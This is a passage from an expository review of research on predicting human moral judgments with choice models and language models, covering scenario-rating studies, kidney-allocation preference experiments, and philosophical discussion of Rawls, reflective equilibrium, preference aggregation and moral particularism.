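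For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues wrote 12 new scenarios that hid the relevant features among irrelevant details. Several models were now significantly worse than people at identifying the relevant features. The researchers take this as evidence that standard scenarios make the task much easier by leaving out most irrelevant details. It is fairly good evidence, but the new scenarios were also unpublished, while the old ones might have been in the models' training text. Testing the models on the new scenarios with and without the irrelevant details would show how much of the drop comes from those details.

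This study had people judge the quality of moral reasoning and did not measure how accurately models predict ratings. The study is still relevant to prediction because a model that overlooks the fact people care about can match their rating only by luck.

### Rankings that change with the order of the options

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested the more recent models GPT-5.2, Llama 4, and versions of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. They presented pairs of moral violations, such as one of loyalty and one of sanctity, and recorded the probability that the model would call each one worse. Seven kinds of violation made 21 pairs per set. Each model judged 12 sets, one for each combination of six severity levels and two option orders.

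The researchers asked whether a single ranking could account for the choices in a set. This requires transitivity: if disloyalty is worse than unfairness, and unfairness is worse than disobedience, then disloyalty must be worse than disobedience. The model's favored options fit a single ranking in 36 of the 60 sets. That is far more than chance would produce, since only about one set in 400 would fit if a coin toss decided the favorite in each pair. Wasson and colleagues nevertheless treat the result as weak and partial structure.

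The more damaging result is that swapping the two options in every pair changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations where there was no ranking, in 26 of 30 cases. At one level of severity, Grok ranked physical harm worst in one order and second least bad in the other. A preference for whichever option comes first could produce some of the orderly rankings, depending on how the pairs were arranged.

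All this disappeared when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over the 12 sets. Four of the five models then had a consistent ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad, as most people rank them. The researchers call this an artifact, since for most of these models the averaged ranking matched none of the individual ones. That is a serious objection to the claim that the models hold a ranking of values, but a weaker one to using them as predictors. Averaging over both orders is a sensible way to cancel a preference for one position, and Goel and colleagues did the same with their Moral Machine network. Researchers can't trust an answer they get by asking only once, in one order.

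All five models answered without reasoning first, because the method uses the probabilities of the first word. Models that reason before answering might be more stable.

### The case for a first guess

Dillion and colleagues suggest using models to supplement human participants rather than replace them altogether. Researchers could use models to try out half-formed ideas, to test draft questions before a study, and as an extra check after collecting human data. In their view, a model's answer should shift a researcher's expectations only slightly. They expect models to do best when obvious features, such as whether a harm was intentional, decide the judgment, and worse when intuitions compete. For example, people condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not.

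Some later evidence supports this limited use. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) cites a 2026 study in *Nature* in which models predicted the average effects of treatments across many social science experiments. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) describes work in which careful prompts and demographic information helped some models approximate the full distribution of people's answers. It also warns that details as minor as formatting can greatly change a model's output.

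The main objection comes from *AI language models cannot replace human research participants* (2024), which argues, in reply to Dillion and colleagues, that human subjects are indispensable. As Schröder and colleagues summarize the argument, even a model that was nearly always right would leave enough doubt that researchers would have to collect human answers anyway, and they could then use those instead. This is decisive for a study of 30 scenarios, but less so for a researcher who has 5,000 candidate scenarios and can afford to have people rate 200. If those 200 were a random sample of the 5,000, the human ratings would show how far to trust the model on the rest and allow the researcher to correct its exaggerated scores.

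Accuracy also depends on whose ratings a model is predicting. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which Zewail and colleagues asked models to estimate how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer a questionnaire about moral values. Compared with the answers of 90,802 people, the estimates were too high for Western countries and too low for non-Western ones, with the largest gaps for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. Prompting in local languages did not remove the pattern. A model may therefore give a useful first guess about American opinion but a misleading one about Nigerian opinion.

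### What a rating without factors adds to theory

A choice model shows which features produced the rating it predicts, whereas a general language model returns only the rating. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* lists "interpreting alignment as explanation" among the mistakes researchers make with such predictions.

Asking the model for its reasons is a poor substitute, as Wu and Dreher's experiment suggests. Five models and two groups of people rated the character and motives of a doctor who learns that a colleague is billing for work never done and either stays silent or reports it. All the models and both groups rated the doctor's character higher when the doctor reported the fraud. The models also rated the doctor who reported it as keener to help others, by 0.7 to 3.5 points on a six-point scale. People's ratings of that motive did not change,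 but their ratings of the doctor's wish to harm the colleague rose by 0.7 points. A psychologist who relied on the models' explanation would have wrongly concluded that people saw the doctor who reported the fraud as keener to help others.

The language model's accuracy can still serve as a benchmark for theories. Dillion and colleagues suggest that moral judgments may be easy to predict because they depend on a few features of a scenario, namely an intentional agent, some damage and a vulnerable victim. A researcher could test this small hand-built theory by coding the 464 scenarios for these features and fitting a weight to each. If the weighted sum correlated with human ratings almost as strongly as the language model's predictions did (0.95), the theory would account for most of what the model predicts. If the correlation were much weaker, researchers could look for missing factors in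 the scenarios where the theory and the model disagreed, as in SRM.

That search needs a reference that is accurate in the cases the theory gets wrong. A language model might be accurate enough on the original scenarios once the researcher had rescaled its ratings, but it would mislead on the reworded ones. For example, a theory that considered who was wronged would correctly predict that closing a door on a mosquito is harmless. Because GPT-4o-mini rated that act −3.3, the researcher would count the correct prediction among the theory's largest errors.

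## Predicting who people would give a kidney to

Most of the models described so far predict a crowd's answers, and the largest datasets concern imaginary car crashes. Research on kidney allocation models individual people's choices in a decision that transplant programs actually face, because far more patients need kidneys than donors can supply. In the basic task, a participant reads short descriptions of two patients and decides which should get the only available kidney. The descriptions list features such as age, number of dependents, the years of life a transplant would add, and how much the patient drank before diagnosis. The participants are members of the public, and their answers don't affect any real patient's treatment.

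### From choices to weights

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, asked 100 people which attributes a kidney policy should consider. The most common answers were age, health-related behavior and general health. The researchers gave each attribute two values: 30 or 70 years old, one drink a month or five a day, and healthy or with skin cancer in remission. These values combine to make eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs, and 289 people judged every pair.

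They analyzed the choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each kind of patient a score p:

P(choose i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

Each score is e raised to the power of the patient's value. The young, healthy light drinker scores 1 and the same patient with cancer scores 0.236, so the model predicts that 1/1.236, or 81%, of people will choose the first. The scores measure how reliably people prefer one patient to another. Freedman and colleagues point out that a score four times as high doesn't mean that saving that patient is four times as important.

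An additive version has one weight for each attribute. Being 70 lowers a patient's value by about 2.4, heavy drinking by 2.0 and cancer by 1.2. The published table seems to attach several scores to the wrong patients, so these weights assume the order that makes the arithmetic consistent. A 30-year-old heavy drinker has a value 0.4 higher than a 70-year-old light drinker, and the model predicts that 60% of people will choose the younger patient. If the younger patient also has cancer, the prediction falls to 30%.

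Freedman and colleagues proposed using the scores in kidney exchanges. A patient in an exchange has a willing donor whose kidney is incompatible, and swaps donors with another patient in the same position. Software looks for the set of swaps that produces the most transplants, and several sets may tie. The scores are used only to break these ties. One favored patient never displaces two others, because nobody in the survey had compared groups of different sizes.

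In simulations of five years of matching, about 62% of patients found a match with or without the scores. With the scores, the highest-ranked patients found a match nearly twice as often as the lowest-ranked. Most of this difference was among patients with hard-to-match blood types. When the researchers replaced the scores with almost equal ones in the same order (1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on), the results hardly changed. A model used to break ties therefore has to get people's ranking of patients right, but not the exact weights. Freedman and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept and advise against using their weights in a real exchange.

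### The same person, ten times

These scores pool everyone's answers. Estimating one person's weights requires either many answers from that person or information from other people's answers, as in Kim and colleagues' hierarchical model. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked participants to judge 60 pairs of patients in each of ten sessions over two weeks. Study One described patients by decades of life gained, child dependents, drinks per day and past serious crimes. Study Two used years of life gained, elderly dependents, years on the waiting list, expected working hours and obesity. The results come from participants who gave at least 300 answers, 19 in Study One and 52 in Study Two.

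The researchers fitted a separate choice model to each person's answers, with one weight for each feature. Suppose someone's weights are 1.0 for each extra decade of life and 0.8 for each dependent. Patient A would gain one decade more than patient B but has two fewer dependents, and they are otherwise alike. A's score is therefore 1.6 − 1.0 = 0.6 lower than B's, and the model predicts a 35% chance that this person will choose A.

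Six pairs came up again in every session, and in Study Two they came up twice per session. The researchers shuffled the positions of the patients and the order of the features to make the repeats harder to notice. They defined stability as the share of a person's answers to a repeated pair that matched that person's more frequent choice. These are the results for Study Two:

| Repeated pair | Answers favoring the more popular patient | Average stability |
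|---|---|---|
| Three clear cases | Over 99% | 99.0–99.6% |
| First contested case | 63% | 85.8% |
| Second contested case | 53% | 86.4% |
| Third contested case | 72% | 87.9% |

People departed from their usual choice on contested cases 12% to 14% of the time. In Study One, they did so 10% of the time on the only repeated case that was truly contested. Only 5 of the 52 people in Study Two made the same choice every time on all six pairs. Boerstler and colleagues note that 8% to 20% of people changed their answers in an earlier study of trolley-like dilemmas.

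These percentages make people look more consistent than they would in an ordinary retest. Someone who chooses A 14 times out of 20 has a stability of 70%, but two of those answers picked at random will differ 44% of the time. The published averages and spreads imply that two answers by the same person to a contested case would differ about one time in five.

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause of the inconsistent answers. Participants in Study Two saw a window asking them to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of trials. They also took longer when they departed from their usual choice, by an average of 4.6 seconds in the second contested case. The number of features on which the patients differed explained little, since the patients in one of the clear cases differed on as many features as those in the contested cases.

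The reversals put a noise ceiling on predictions for an individual, whereas the ceiling in the Moral Machine data came from disagreement between people. A model that always predicts the same answer to a case can't be right more often than the person gives their usual answer, which is about 87% of the time on average in these contested cases.

Boerstler and colleagues also looked for instability beyond the repeated pairs. They trained a separate random forest on each participant's choices from each session, then compared the forests' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two forests trained on the same person agreed about 80% of the time on average, compared with 88% for simulated people who always applied one fixed list of rules. The researchers take the gap as evidence that participants changed how they decided between sessions.

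More than half of the disagreement, though, appeared even for consistent simulated people, because 60 answers are too few to estimate a model precisely. The simulated people also never varied their answers on close calls, so a simulation with fixed weights and some randomness would be a fairer comparison and might reproduce the rest of the disagreement. The finding that people agreed with themselves only about six points more than with each other (75% in Study One and 73% in Study Two) also calls for caution, because the forests for comparing different people were trained on all of each person's sessions, while those for comparing a person with themselves were trained on one session each.

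### How people explain their choices

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* to find out how people reach these decisions. Each interviewee chose between the patients in three pairs and explained the choices. Two of the pairs were contested cases from the stability study, and the interviewees also split on them, 14 to 6 and 12 to 8.

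Half of the interviewees used thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Others considered waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the interviewer had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. An ordinary weighted sum can't represent these rules. Suppose someone adds 1.0 to a patient's value for having any dependents. They will favor a patient with one dependent over a patient with none 73% of the time, and will be indifferent between one dependent and two. A model with a weight of 0.5 per dependent predicts that they will favor the patient with more dependents 62% of the time in both comparisons.

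A researcher can fix that and still use an additive model by replacing the number of dependents with a yes-or-no feature. Interactions between features are a deeper problem. Two interviewees said that child dependents mattered only when the children, or the patient, were young, so no single weight on dependents would be right. But some of the reported shifts in weight may not be real. One person reported putting more weight on waiting time in one pair because the patients were more alike in other ways. In a sum with fixed weights, waiting time would also decide more choices when the other differences are small.

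People also simplified their decisions. Several ignored small differences, and some then chose by a single important feature. One interviewee, torn between a patient with a dependent and one who would live ten years longer, said, "in a spot of indecisiveness, I went with the amount of years". Others gave each patient points and compared the totals. When Keswani and colleagues showed the interviewees five possible strategies, many picked weighing and adding features as the closest to their own, but could give only a rough order of importance, not precise weights.

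Six of the 20 interviewees expressed uncertainty about their judgments, and some of them said more information might change their decision. Four changed their minds during the interview about whether a feature was relevant. Two of these four changed their minds about dependents when the interviewer asked for their reasons.

Explanations like these are a good source of hypotheses but weak evidence of how people decide. In Mikhail and colleagues' early study of trolley cases, people consistently failed to state the principles their judgments followed. An interviewee who describes a threshold may be making a vaguer process sound more exact than it was, and asking people to justify a choice may itself encourage them to use rules.

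### Models built from decision rules

Some of the same researchers then built a model that can represent such rules. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) describe a decision in two stages. The person first edits each feature, for example by ignoring it or applying a threshold, and then combines the edited features:

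P(choose A) = σ( Σ [hᵢ(aᵢ) − hᵢ(bᵢ)] )

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two patients' values on feature i, σ is the logistic rule, and hᵢ is a curve that the model learns from the person's answers. If every curve is a straight line, this is an ordinary choice model. A threshold appears as a step in the curve. To allow for interactions, the researchers let one feature change the curves of the others. They also required every curve to keep rising or keep falling.

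They tested the model on 15 participants from Boerstler and colleagues' Study One and 40 from Study Two. They fitted it to each person separately, training on 70% of the answers and testing on the rest. They also simulated five decision-makers who used known rules. The table gives average accuracy on the test answers.

| Model | Study One | Study Two | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage rules | 90% | 90% | 89% |
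| Logistic regression (straight lines) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Curves free to rise and fall | 87% | 84% | 88% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

For the simulated people, who used thresholds, the rules beat straight lines by four points. For real people the advantage was at most one point, while the scores had a standard deviation of five or six. Black-box models did no better than either. *Towards machine learning for moral choice analysis in health economics* (Smeele, Chorus and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 277 studies and warned that conventional additive models are risky for moral decisions, since people often rely on heuristics and emotions. If so, using an additive model barely reduced accuracy here. The third row suggests why the two-stage model beat the more flexible ones. It is a structured prior that assumes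 more of a feature never switches from helping a patient to hurting one, which keeps it from fitting noise in a few hundred answers.

The case for the rules therefore rests on what a reader can learn from them. For one participant in Study One, the fitted curves show that having any dependents mattered much more than having a second one, and that years of life gained mattered only for patients without dependents. The model correctly predicted 78% of this person's test answers, compared with 76% for logistic regression, which captured neither pattern. A decision tree captured both but predicted 70% correctly.

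Cousins and colleagues could check whether the model had recovered the simulated people's true rules. One simulated decision-maker gave a point to the patient with more years to gain, a point to any patient with dependents and a point for waiting more than six years, then added random noise to the difference between the two patients' scores. The learned curves had steps in the right places. Real people's rules can't be checked this way, and a two-point gain in accuracy is weak evidence that someone uses a particular rule. It would help to fit the model to people's choices, interview the same people, and see whether the learned thresholds match the ones they describe.

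### Language models with the same patients

In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues at Penn State and Mozilla.ai gave these tasks to nine general language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers presented the work in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. All nine models have since been superseded, so the results may not hold for current ones.

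In the first experiment, each model chose between the patients in 14 pairs from an earlier human study, 60 times per pair. In nine of the pairs, the patients differed only in age, drinking or number of dependents. Most models agreed with the human majority about age and drinking but not about dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually chose the patient with fewer dependents. The order of the patients may explain this model's choices. The patient with fewer dependents was patient A in all three pairs that differed only in dependents, and when the researchers put patient B first, the model's preferred patient changed in 36% of the 14 pairs.

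Dickerson and colleagues tested how the models combine attributes by reusing the eight kinds of patient from Freedman and colleagues. Every model agreed with people about the top two and the bottom two. Among the middle four, people gave age priority over drinking, while many models did the reverse. Some models decided by a single attribute. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the light drinker. People made exceptions, preferring a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank to a 30-year-old heavy drinker with cancer.

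The models also matched people on Boerstler and colleagues' clear cases but often differed from the majority on the contested ones. They gave more weight than people did to years gained and working hours, and less to waiting time and obesity. Differing from a majority of only 53% in one case means little, but a consistent difference in weights across several cases is better evidence of a real disagreement.

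Across the 14 pairs, 17.3% of human answers went against the human majority. Models went against their own usual choices in 0.2% to 6.2% of answers, depending on the model. Dickerson and colleagues argue that this is the relevant comparison because in practice many users would put their questions to a single model. But as in the Moral Machine comparisons, the human figure mostly reflects disagreement between people. A closer comparison is with one person answering the same question repeatedly. In Boerstler and colleagues' data, individuals answered inconsistently about 1% of the time on clear cases and 10% to 14% on contested ones.

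The researchers then added the option of flipping a coin. People used it across most of the pairs, but the models hardly ever did. Among the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, though still much less than people. Rewording the option, such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information", made some difference to a few models, but they still rarely chose it. It is unclear what a person's coin flip means. Hosseini suggests in Fetzer (2026), *Who gets the kidney?*, a university news article with the same title as the paper, that people may flip a coin because they don't want to accept agency. If so, they might flip it even when one patient seems more deserving.

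Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four smaller language models on the first 30 of 40 decisions from each of 132 people, then tested them on the last ten. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the best model, Qwen-3-14B, from 58.0% to 76.7% when people had to choose, and from 45.2% to 65.8% when they could flip a coin instead. A simple decision tree trained only on this dataset reached 77.6% and 64.4%, so the language model's general knowledge gave it no clear advantage.

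After fine-tuning, the models did flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips fell on answers where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the flips that people made. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that the models did not learn when indecision is appropriate. That conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the prompts described the patients but not the person answering. Suppose that, for each pair of patients, a quarter of people flip a coin. A model that also flips a quarter of the time would match that rate, yet three-quarters of its flips would fall on answers where the person had chosen a patient, and it would miss three-quarters of the flips that people made. A better test would compare the models' share of flips on each pair with people's share.

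### Is there a fixed function to learn?

A person who reverses a decision may still have fixed weights. The person in the earlier example has a 35% chance of choosing patient A each time the pair appears, and so will often give different answers without changing their mind. Boerstler and colleagues' data fit this account fairly well. On the contested cases, people's answers were less stable when their fitted weights gave the two patients closer values, with a rank correlation of 0.54. The repeated answers made up a fifth of the data used to fit the weights, which may have inflated the correlation somewhat. If this account is right, there is a function to learn, but it gives a probability, and a model that reports only the likelier patient omits part of what it should predict.

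In the interviews, some people decided halfway through that dependents matter after all. They had changed the weight they gave to dependents, or perhaps had no settled weight before someone asked. Cousins and colleagues accept that their model describes an ideal. It assumes that the order of the patients makes no difference and that the chance of choosing A over C follows from the chances of choosing A over B and B over C. People sometimes violate both assumptions.

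Study Two offers a way to tell the two accounts apart because each repeated pair appeared twice in every session. If people have fixed weights and some randomness, two answers from the same session should differ as often as two answers given two weeks apart. If their weights drift, disagreement should grow with time. However, memory could produce the same pattern, since participants who remember their earlier answer within a session may repeat it.

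The close cases that reveal the most about how a person trades one feature against another also get the least reliable answers. Answers to clear cases are stable but reveal little, since almost any sensible weights predict them. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) proposes asking people repeatedly over a period of time, to separate deeply held views from fleeting ones. If a person's weights are fixed, each session improves the estimates, as with any noisy measurement. But if people form their preferences while answering, the earlier sessions help create the views that later ones measure, and averaging the answers may yield weights that the person never held.

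## What accurate prediction does and does not show about ethics

The models described so far predict what people judge to be right. Using those predictions to support a claim about what is right requires a further premise about why people's judgments count as evidence. Accurate prediction cannot establish that premise, because a model trained on prejudiced judgments scores well by reproducing the prejudice, as Delphi did in places. Moral philosophers have tried to establish it, and the best-known attempt starts with a procedure much like fitting a model.

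### Rawls's decision procedure

The philosopher John Rawls set out this procedure in 1951, in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*. He first defines a class of competent judges and selects their "considered" judgments. He then looks for an explication, a set of principles that any competent person could apply consistently and, by doing so, would reach the same judgment as the judges in each case. He assumes that the considered judgments of competent judges are the most likely to be right, so principles that fit them should be close to the reasonable moral principles, if any exist.

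The principles in an explication must lead someone who follows them to the same judgments, but they need not be what caused those judgments. Quinlan and Cohen's objection that answers do not reveal the reasoning behind them is therefore a problem for psychologists but not for Rawls. He does require that the principles be few and that an average competent person be able to understand them in ordinary language. A neural network meets neither requirement. Agrawal and colleagues' final choice model has 211 weights, so at best it could help someone write an explication.

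Rawls defines competent judges by traits that help a person come to know things. They need only normal intelligence, but they must know the facts of the case, look for reasons on both sides, allow for their own biases, and consider each person's interests as carefully as their own. Participants in the large datasets were not selected in this way. Attention checks exclude careless participants, but that is a much lower standard. A representative sample would not solve the problem either, because it would include many people who lack these traits.

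Rawls also sets conditions on the judgments themselves:

| Condition | Moral Machine | Kidney studies |
|---|---|---|
| The judge has nothing to gain or fear | Met | Met |
| The conflict is real and of a familiar kind | Not met | Not met, though transplant programs face similar choices |
| The judge has looked into the facts and heard each side | Not met | Not met |
| The judge feels certain | Players could not express doubt | Six of 20 interviewees expressed uncertainty |
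| Competent judges agree, and agree over time | Unlikely in close dilemmas | Not met in contested cases |
| The judge did not consciously apply a moral principle | Unknown | Doubtful for interviewees who described explicit rules |

Using hypothetical cases is one of the less serious failures, because Rawls's ban on them would also exclude the trolley problem and similar thought experiments, which moral philosophers now use all the time. His demand for agreement is harder to give up, because he sees no reason to trust a judgment on which competent people disagree. But as in the kidney studies, clear cases reveal little about how people trade one consideration against another, so the judgments that pass Rawls's filter may come from cases too easy to show which principles hard cases require.

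Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as carrying out Rawls's proposal on a large scale. They describe the proposal as crowdsourcing moral opinions from a wide variety of people, but this description leaves out Rawls's selection of judges and judgments, which was meant to make the results credible.

### When principles correct judgments

Jiang and colleagues accept that a crowd can share a prejudice. They say that Rawls dealt with this later, by letting principles guide the patterns drawn from judgments, but he had already let principles overrule judgments in his 1951 paper, which gives four tests of a principle. The principle should fit considered judgments, win competent judges over in open discussion, and settle cases that had puzzled them. Finally, when people notice that it conflicts with some of their judgments, they should decide that those judgments were mistaken. A model's accuracy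 on held-out data bears only on the first test.

One of Rawls's principles is that the strength of a claim depends on the need that the good would satisfy, so a claim to food depends on hunger. Applied to kidneys, this principle would ignore past drinking, but in Freedman and colleagues' model heavy drinking counted against a patient almost as much as being 70 rather than 30. Either the principle needs an exception for people who contributed to their own illness, or the judgments are wrong. Rawls would like to trace a mistaken judgment to a false belief or a bias. If people stopped penalizing drinkers on learning that alcohol had not caused the disease, that would support the principle. If they still penalized drinkers, the principle might be incomplete, or they might dislike drinkers.

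Rawls also proposes an impartial lottery, such as drawing cards, when claims are equal and only one can succeed. The coin flips in Dickerson and colleagues' study could therefore be a fair way to settle equal claims rather than a sign of reluctance to decide.

In 1971 Rawls developed these ideas into reflective equilibrium, the mutual adjustment of principles and judgments until they agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* distinguishes a narrow version from the wide version that Rawls favored. In the narrow version, a person looks for principles that match their initial judgments with only minor changes. In the wide version, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant findings from psychology and other sciences, and they may revise anything.

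SRM meets half of this standard. The researcher may revise the choice model, or distrust the network or the data, but never concludes that people judged wrongly. That is right for a psychologist, who studies the judgments people actually make.

In *Computational ethics*, Awad and colleagues propose a computational reflective equilibrium. Researchers would write moral principles as formulas or code, measure the judgments of experts and the public statistically, compare the principles with the judgments on test cases, and revise one or the other where they conflict. Suppose an algorithm gives kidneys to patients in better general health. Tests might show that it disadvantages poor patients, who are more likely to have other illnesses, and the researchers would then reconsider the principle. They might also reconsider the public's judgments, since most people do not know how much pain and inconvenience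 dialysis involves.

Writing principles as code makes conflicts easier to find, but it doesn't determine which side should give way. Awad and colleagues leave that to collective reflection. Critics have made a similar complaint about wide reflective equilibrium in general, calling it nearly empty because it admits every argument and ranks none. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon replies that the method does rule out treating any class of judgments as justified in advance or leaving out any class of considered judgments. On this view, a survey majority is relevant but doesn't settle a moral question.

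Using experts' judgments instead of the public's would not remove the need for correction. The encyclopedia's entry describes a study in which the order and framing of cases influenced professional philosophers' judgments, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. The entry also discusses a proposal to prefer the public's judgments about cases, because philosophers' judgments may already reflect the principles that the cases are supposed to test.

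### Combining people who disagree

People may still disagree after all this reflection. A common response is to combine their views by a vote or an average. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that this doesn't avoid taking a moral position, because someone must still decide whose views count, how to measure and weigh them, and which procedure to use.

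An invented example shows how much the procedure can matter. Three people choose between options A and B, and a choice model describes each of them:

| Person | Value of A minus value of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 55% |
| Second | 0.2 | 55% |
| Third | −1.0 | 27% |

If each person casts one vote for the option they usually choose, A wins by two to one. If a researcher pools many answers from all three, only 46% favor A, so a model of the pooled answers will predict B. Adding up the values also favors B. The vote leaves out how strongly people feel, while the other methods rely on a value of 1.0 meaning the same thing in different people. Using any of these methods is a moral choice if the result will guide action.

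There is also no perfect way to combine people's preferences. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking can always meet three modest conditions: if everyone prefers A to B, the group must too; the group's ranking of A and B must not depend on what people think of C; and no single person may dictate the result. Baum and Slavkovik add that perhaps the group should not make some decisions. For example, if someone wants their phone to block nude images, the majority's view of nudity seems irrelevant.

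Baum and Slavkovik's argument refutes the claim that a voting rule is neutral. They don't say that voting is worse than letting experts choose a principle, and their argument doesn't show that it is. They think designers should state and defend the choices they make.

They also distinguish social aggregation, which combines different people's judgments, from moral aggregation, which combines the considerations that bear on an act. A choice model with one set of weights for everyone does both at once, so it hides how much people disagree. Kim and colleagues' hierarchical model gives each person separate weights, which makes it a better starting point for deciding how to combine people's judgments.

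### Can principles capture morality?

Rawls's procedure assumes that there are principles to find, but moral particularists deny that morality depends on principles. Their best-known argument, which the philosopher Jonathan Dancy has done most to develop, is that a feature can count in favor of an act in one case and against it, or not at all, in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark. Its humor may be a reason to make it, but may be no reason if the remark is also offensive, and may be a stronger reason than usual if the mood is too somber.

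Generalists, who think morality is best understood through principles, can accept all of this. They reply that a longer principle can include the context, such as "humor favors a remark unless the remark is offensive." The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives the example of revising "killing is wrong" to "killing is wrong except in self-defense." Some generalists add that wise people could judge new cases reliably only if a finite number of considerations mattered and a finite number of circumstances changed the effects of those considerations in regular ways. Particularists can answer that even wise people may fail in completely unfamiliar situations.

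Dancy suggested that neural networks might show how people could learn right from wrong without principles. In *Moral Case Classification and the Nonlocality of Reasons* (2013), the philosopher Marcello Guarini tested this idea on a small scale, using a network with 24 hidden units between its input and output. The network received each case one phrase at a time, such as "Jill", "kills" and "Jack", followed by motives or consequences. The cases used two people, two actions (killing and allowing to die), six motives and eight consequences. Guarini trained the network on 59 cases, each labeled permissible or impermissible, and tested it on 267 others.

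Some cases resembled a thought experiment by Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which you wake up connected to a violinist who will die unless your kidneys filter his blood for nine months. In the training set, four cases of letting someone die to escape such a burden were labeled permissible, and four cases of killing for the same purpose were labeled impermissible. The network classified all 33 new cases of each kind the same way.

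Guarini then examined the features separately. The network classified "Jill kills Jack" as impermissible, although it had never trained on that case by itself. It classified a case as permissible when a meaningless input replaced the action and the result was freedom from a burden. In the hidden units, too, killing and revenge generally moved a case toward one side and self-defense toward the other. Guarini concludes that the network behaved as if it followed contributory standards, in which a feature always counts in the same direction but not always by the same amount.

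This is good evidence that the network did not treat each case as an indivisible whole, but weaker evidence against Dancy, who allows features to have a default direction that context can reverse. The network also had little opportunity to learn such reversals, because its cases came from a short list of phrases and its labels followed a regular pattern.

The additive choice model is stricter than Guarini's standards because it fixes both the direction and the size of each feature's effect. The three effects that Agrawal and colleagues retested, such as the milder penalty for children who cross illegally without an adult, require the size to vary but not the direction.

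A model's verdicts may also leave it unclear whether one consideration outweighs another or cancels it. Guarini illustrates the difference with a man who is stuck in the only exit of a cave, trapping many people inside. In one version, they can escape only by killing him. In another they must wound him badly, and in a third they need only ask him to move. Escaping may be permissible in all three, but the killing seems much more like the wounding than like the request, which would be hard to explain if saving many lives canceled the moral weight of killing. The first feature that SRM added to the choice model was ambiguous in the same way, since it could stand for a stronger preference for humans or for an exception to the penalty for crossing illegally.

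### What a finite list of interactions shows

If a model predicts moral judgments from a finite list of features and interactions, whether it supports generalism depends on how short that list can be. Finiteness alone is not enough, because the number of possible Moral Machine dilemmas is finite, so a table with a verdict for each would be finite too. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* calls a standard "surveyable" if its length and complexity are restricted, and in his 2013 paper Guarini asks whether a person could use it as a premise in practical reasoning. By that test, 211 weights are too many, though a summary such as "save people before pets" is short enough.

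Even a short list would be weak evidence for generalism here, because the game's designers built every dilemma from twenty characters and a handful of circumstances. Particularists would expect the moral significance of an illegal crossing to change if the pedestrian were running from an attacker or chasing a child who had wandered into the road, but no dilemma includes such circumstances. Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, doubts that machines will achieve full moral competence but thinks artificial moral agents may be feasible in restricted domains of public morality. The Moral Machine is far more restricted than any real domain, since its designers decided in advance what could vary.

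A model's need for interactions between features does not support particularism, because generalists already allow context to change a feature's effect. A better test would use cases that many people wrote without a fixed list of features to include. Researchers could add the cases in batches and count how many features and exceptions a model needed to keep its accuracy. Generalists would have some support if the count leveled off, and particularists would if it kept rising, although a better choice of features might still lower the count.

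Neither result would settle the philosophical dispute, which is mainly about what makes acts right or wrong. People's judgments might follow a simple rule that is mistaken, or they might be unsystematic even though morality has simple principles. The evidence bears more directly on Dancy's suggestion about learning, because that is a claim about how a mind could work.

### Reason, cause or prejudice?

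A feature can improve a model's predictions of moral judgments without influencing those judgments. Awad and colleagues consider hospitals that must ration beds during an epidemic. A model trained on clinicians' decisions might reveal a factor that the official guidelines omit. The factor could be ethically sound or an unfounded bias, and Awad and colleagues would have ethicists and clinicians decide which, with input from the public. The factor could also be a stand-in for something else. A patient's address, for example, might predict the decisions only because patients from some districts arrive sicker.

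The Moral Machine assigned features at random, so its researchers can conclude that a pedestrian's body size affected whom players saved. But a feature can affect a judgment without being a consideration that supports it.

This distinction is important for interpreting the pattern that Agrawal and colleagues call asymmetric responsibility. When there was no crossing signal, people treated a large person in the car's path almost like someone crossing illegally, but they didn't treat an athlete that way. A descriptive theory is better if it includes this pattern.

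Agrawal and colleagues suspect motivated reasoning. If they are right, people judged who was probably at fault partly by the pedestrians' bodies. The finding that improves the theory would then also discredit those judgments as evidence about fault, and each successful replication would strengthen both conclusions. If people instead let the car continue unless they saw a good reason to swerve, they did not judge fault this way. A critic would then have to object that people saw an athlete's life as a better reason to swerve than a large person's.

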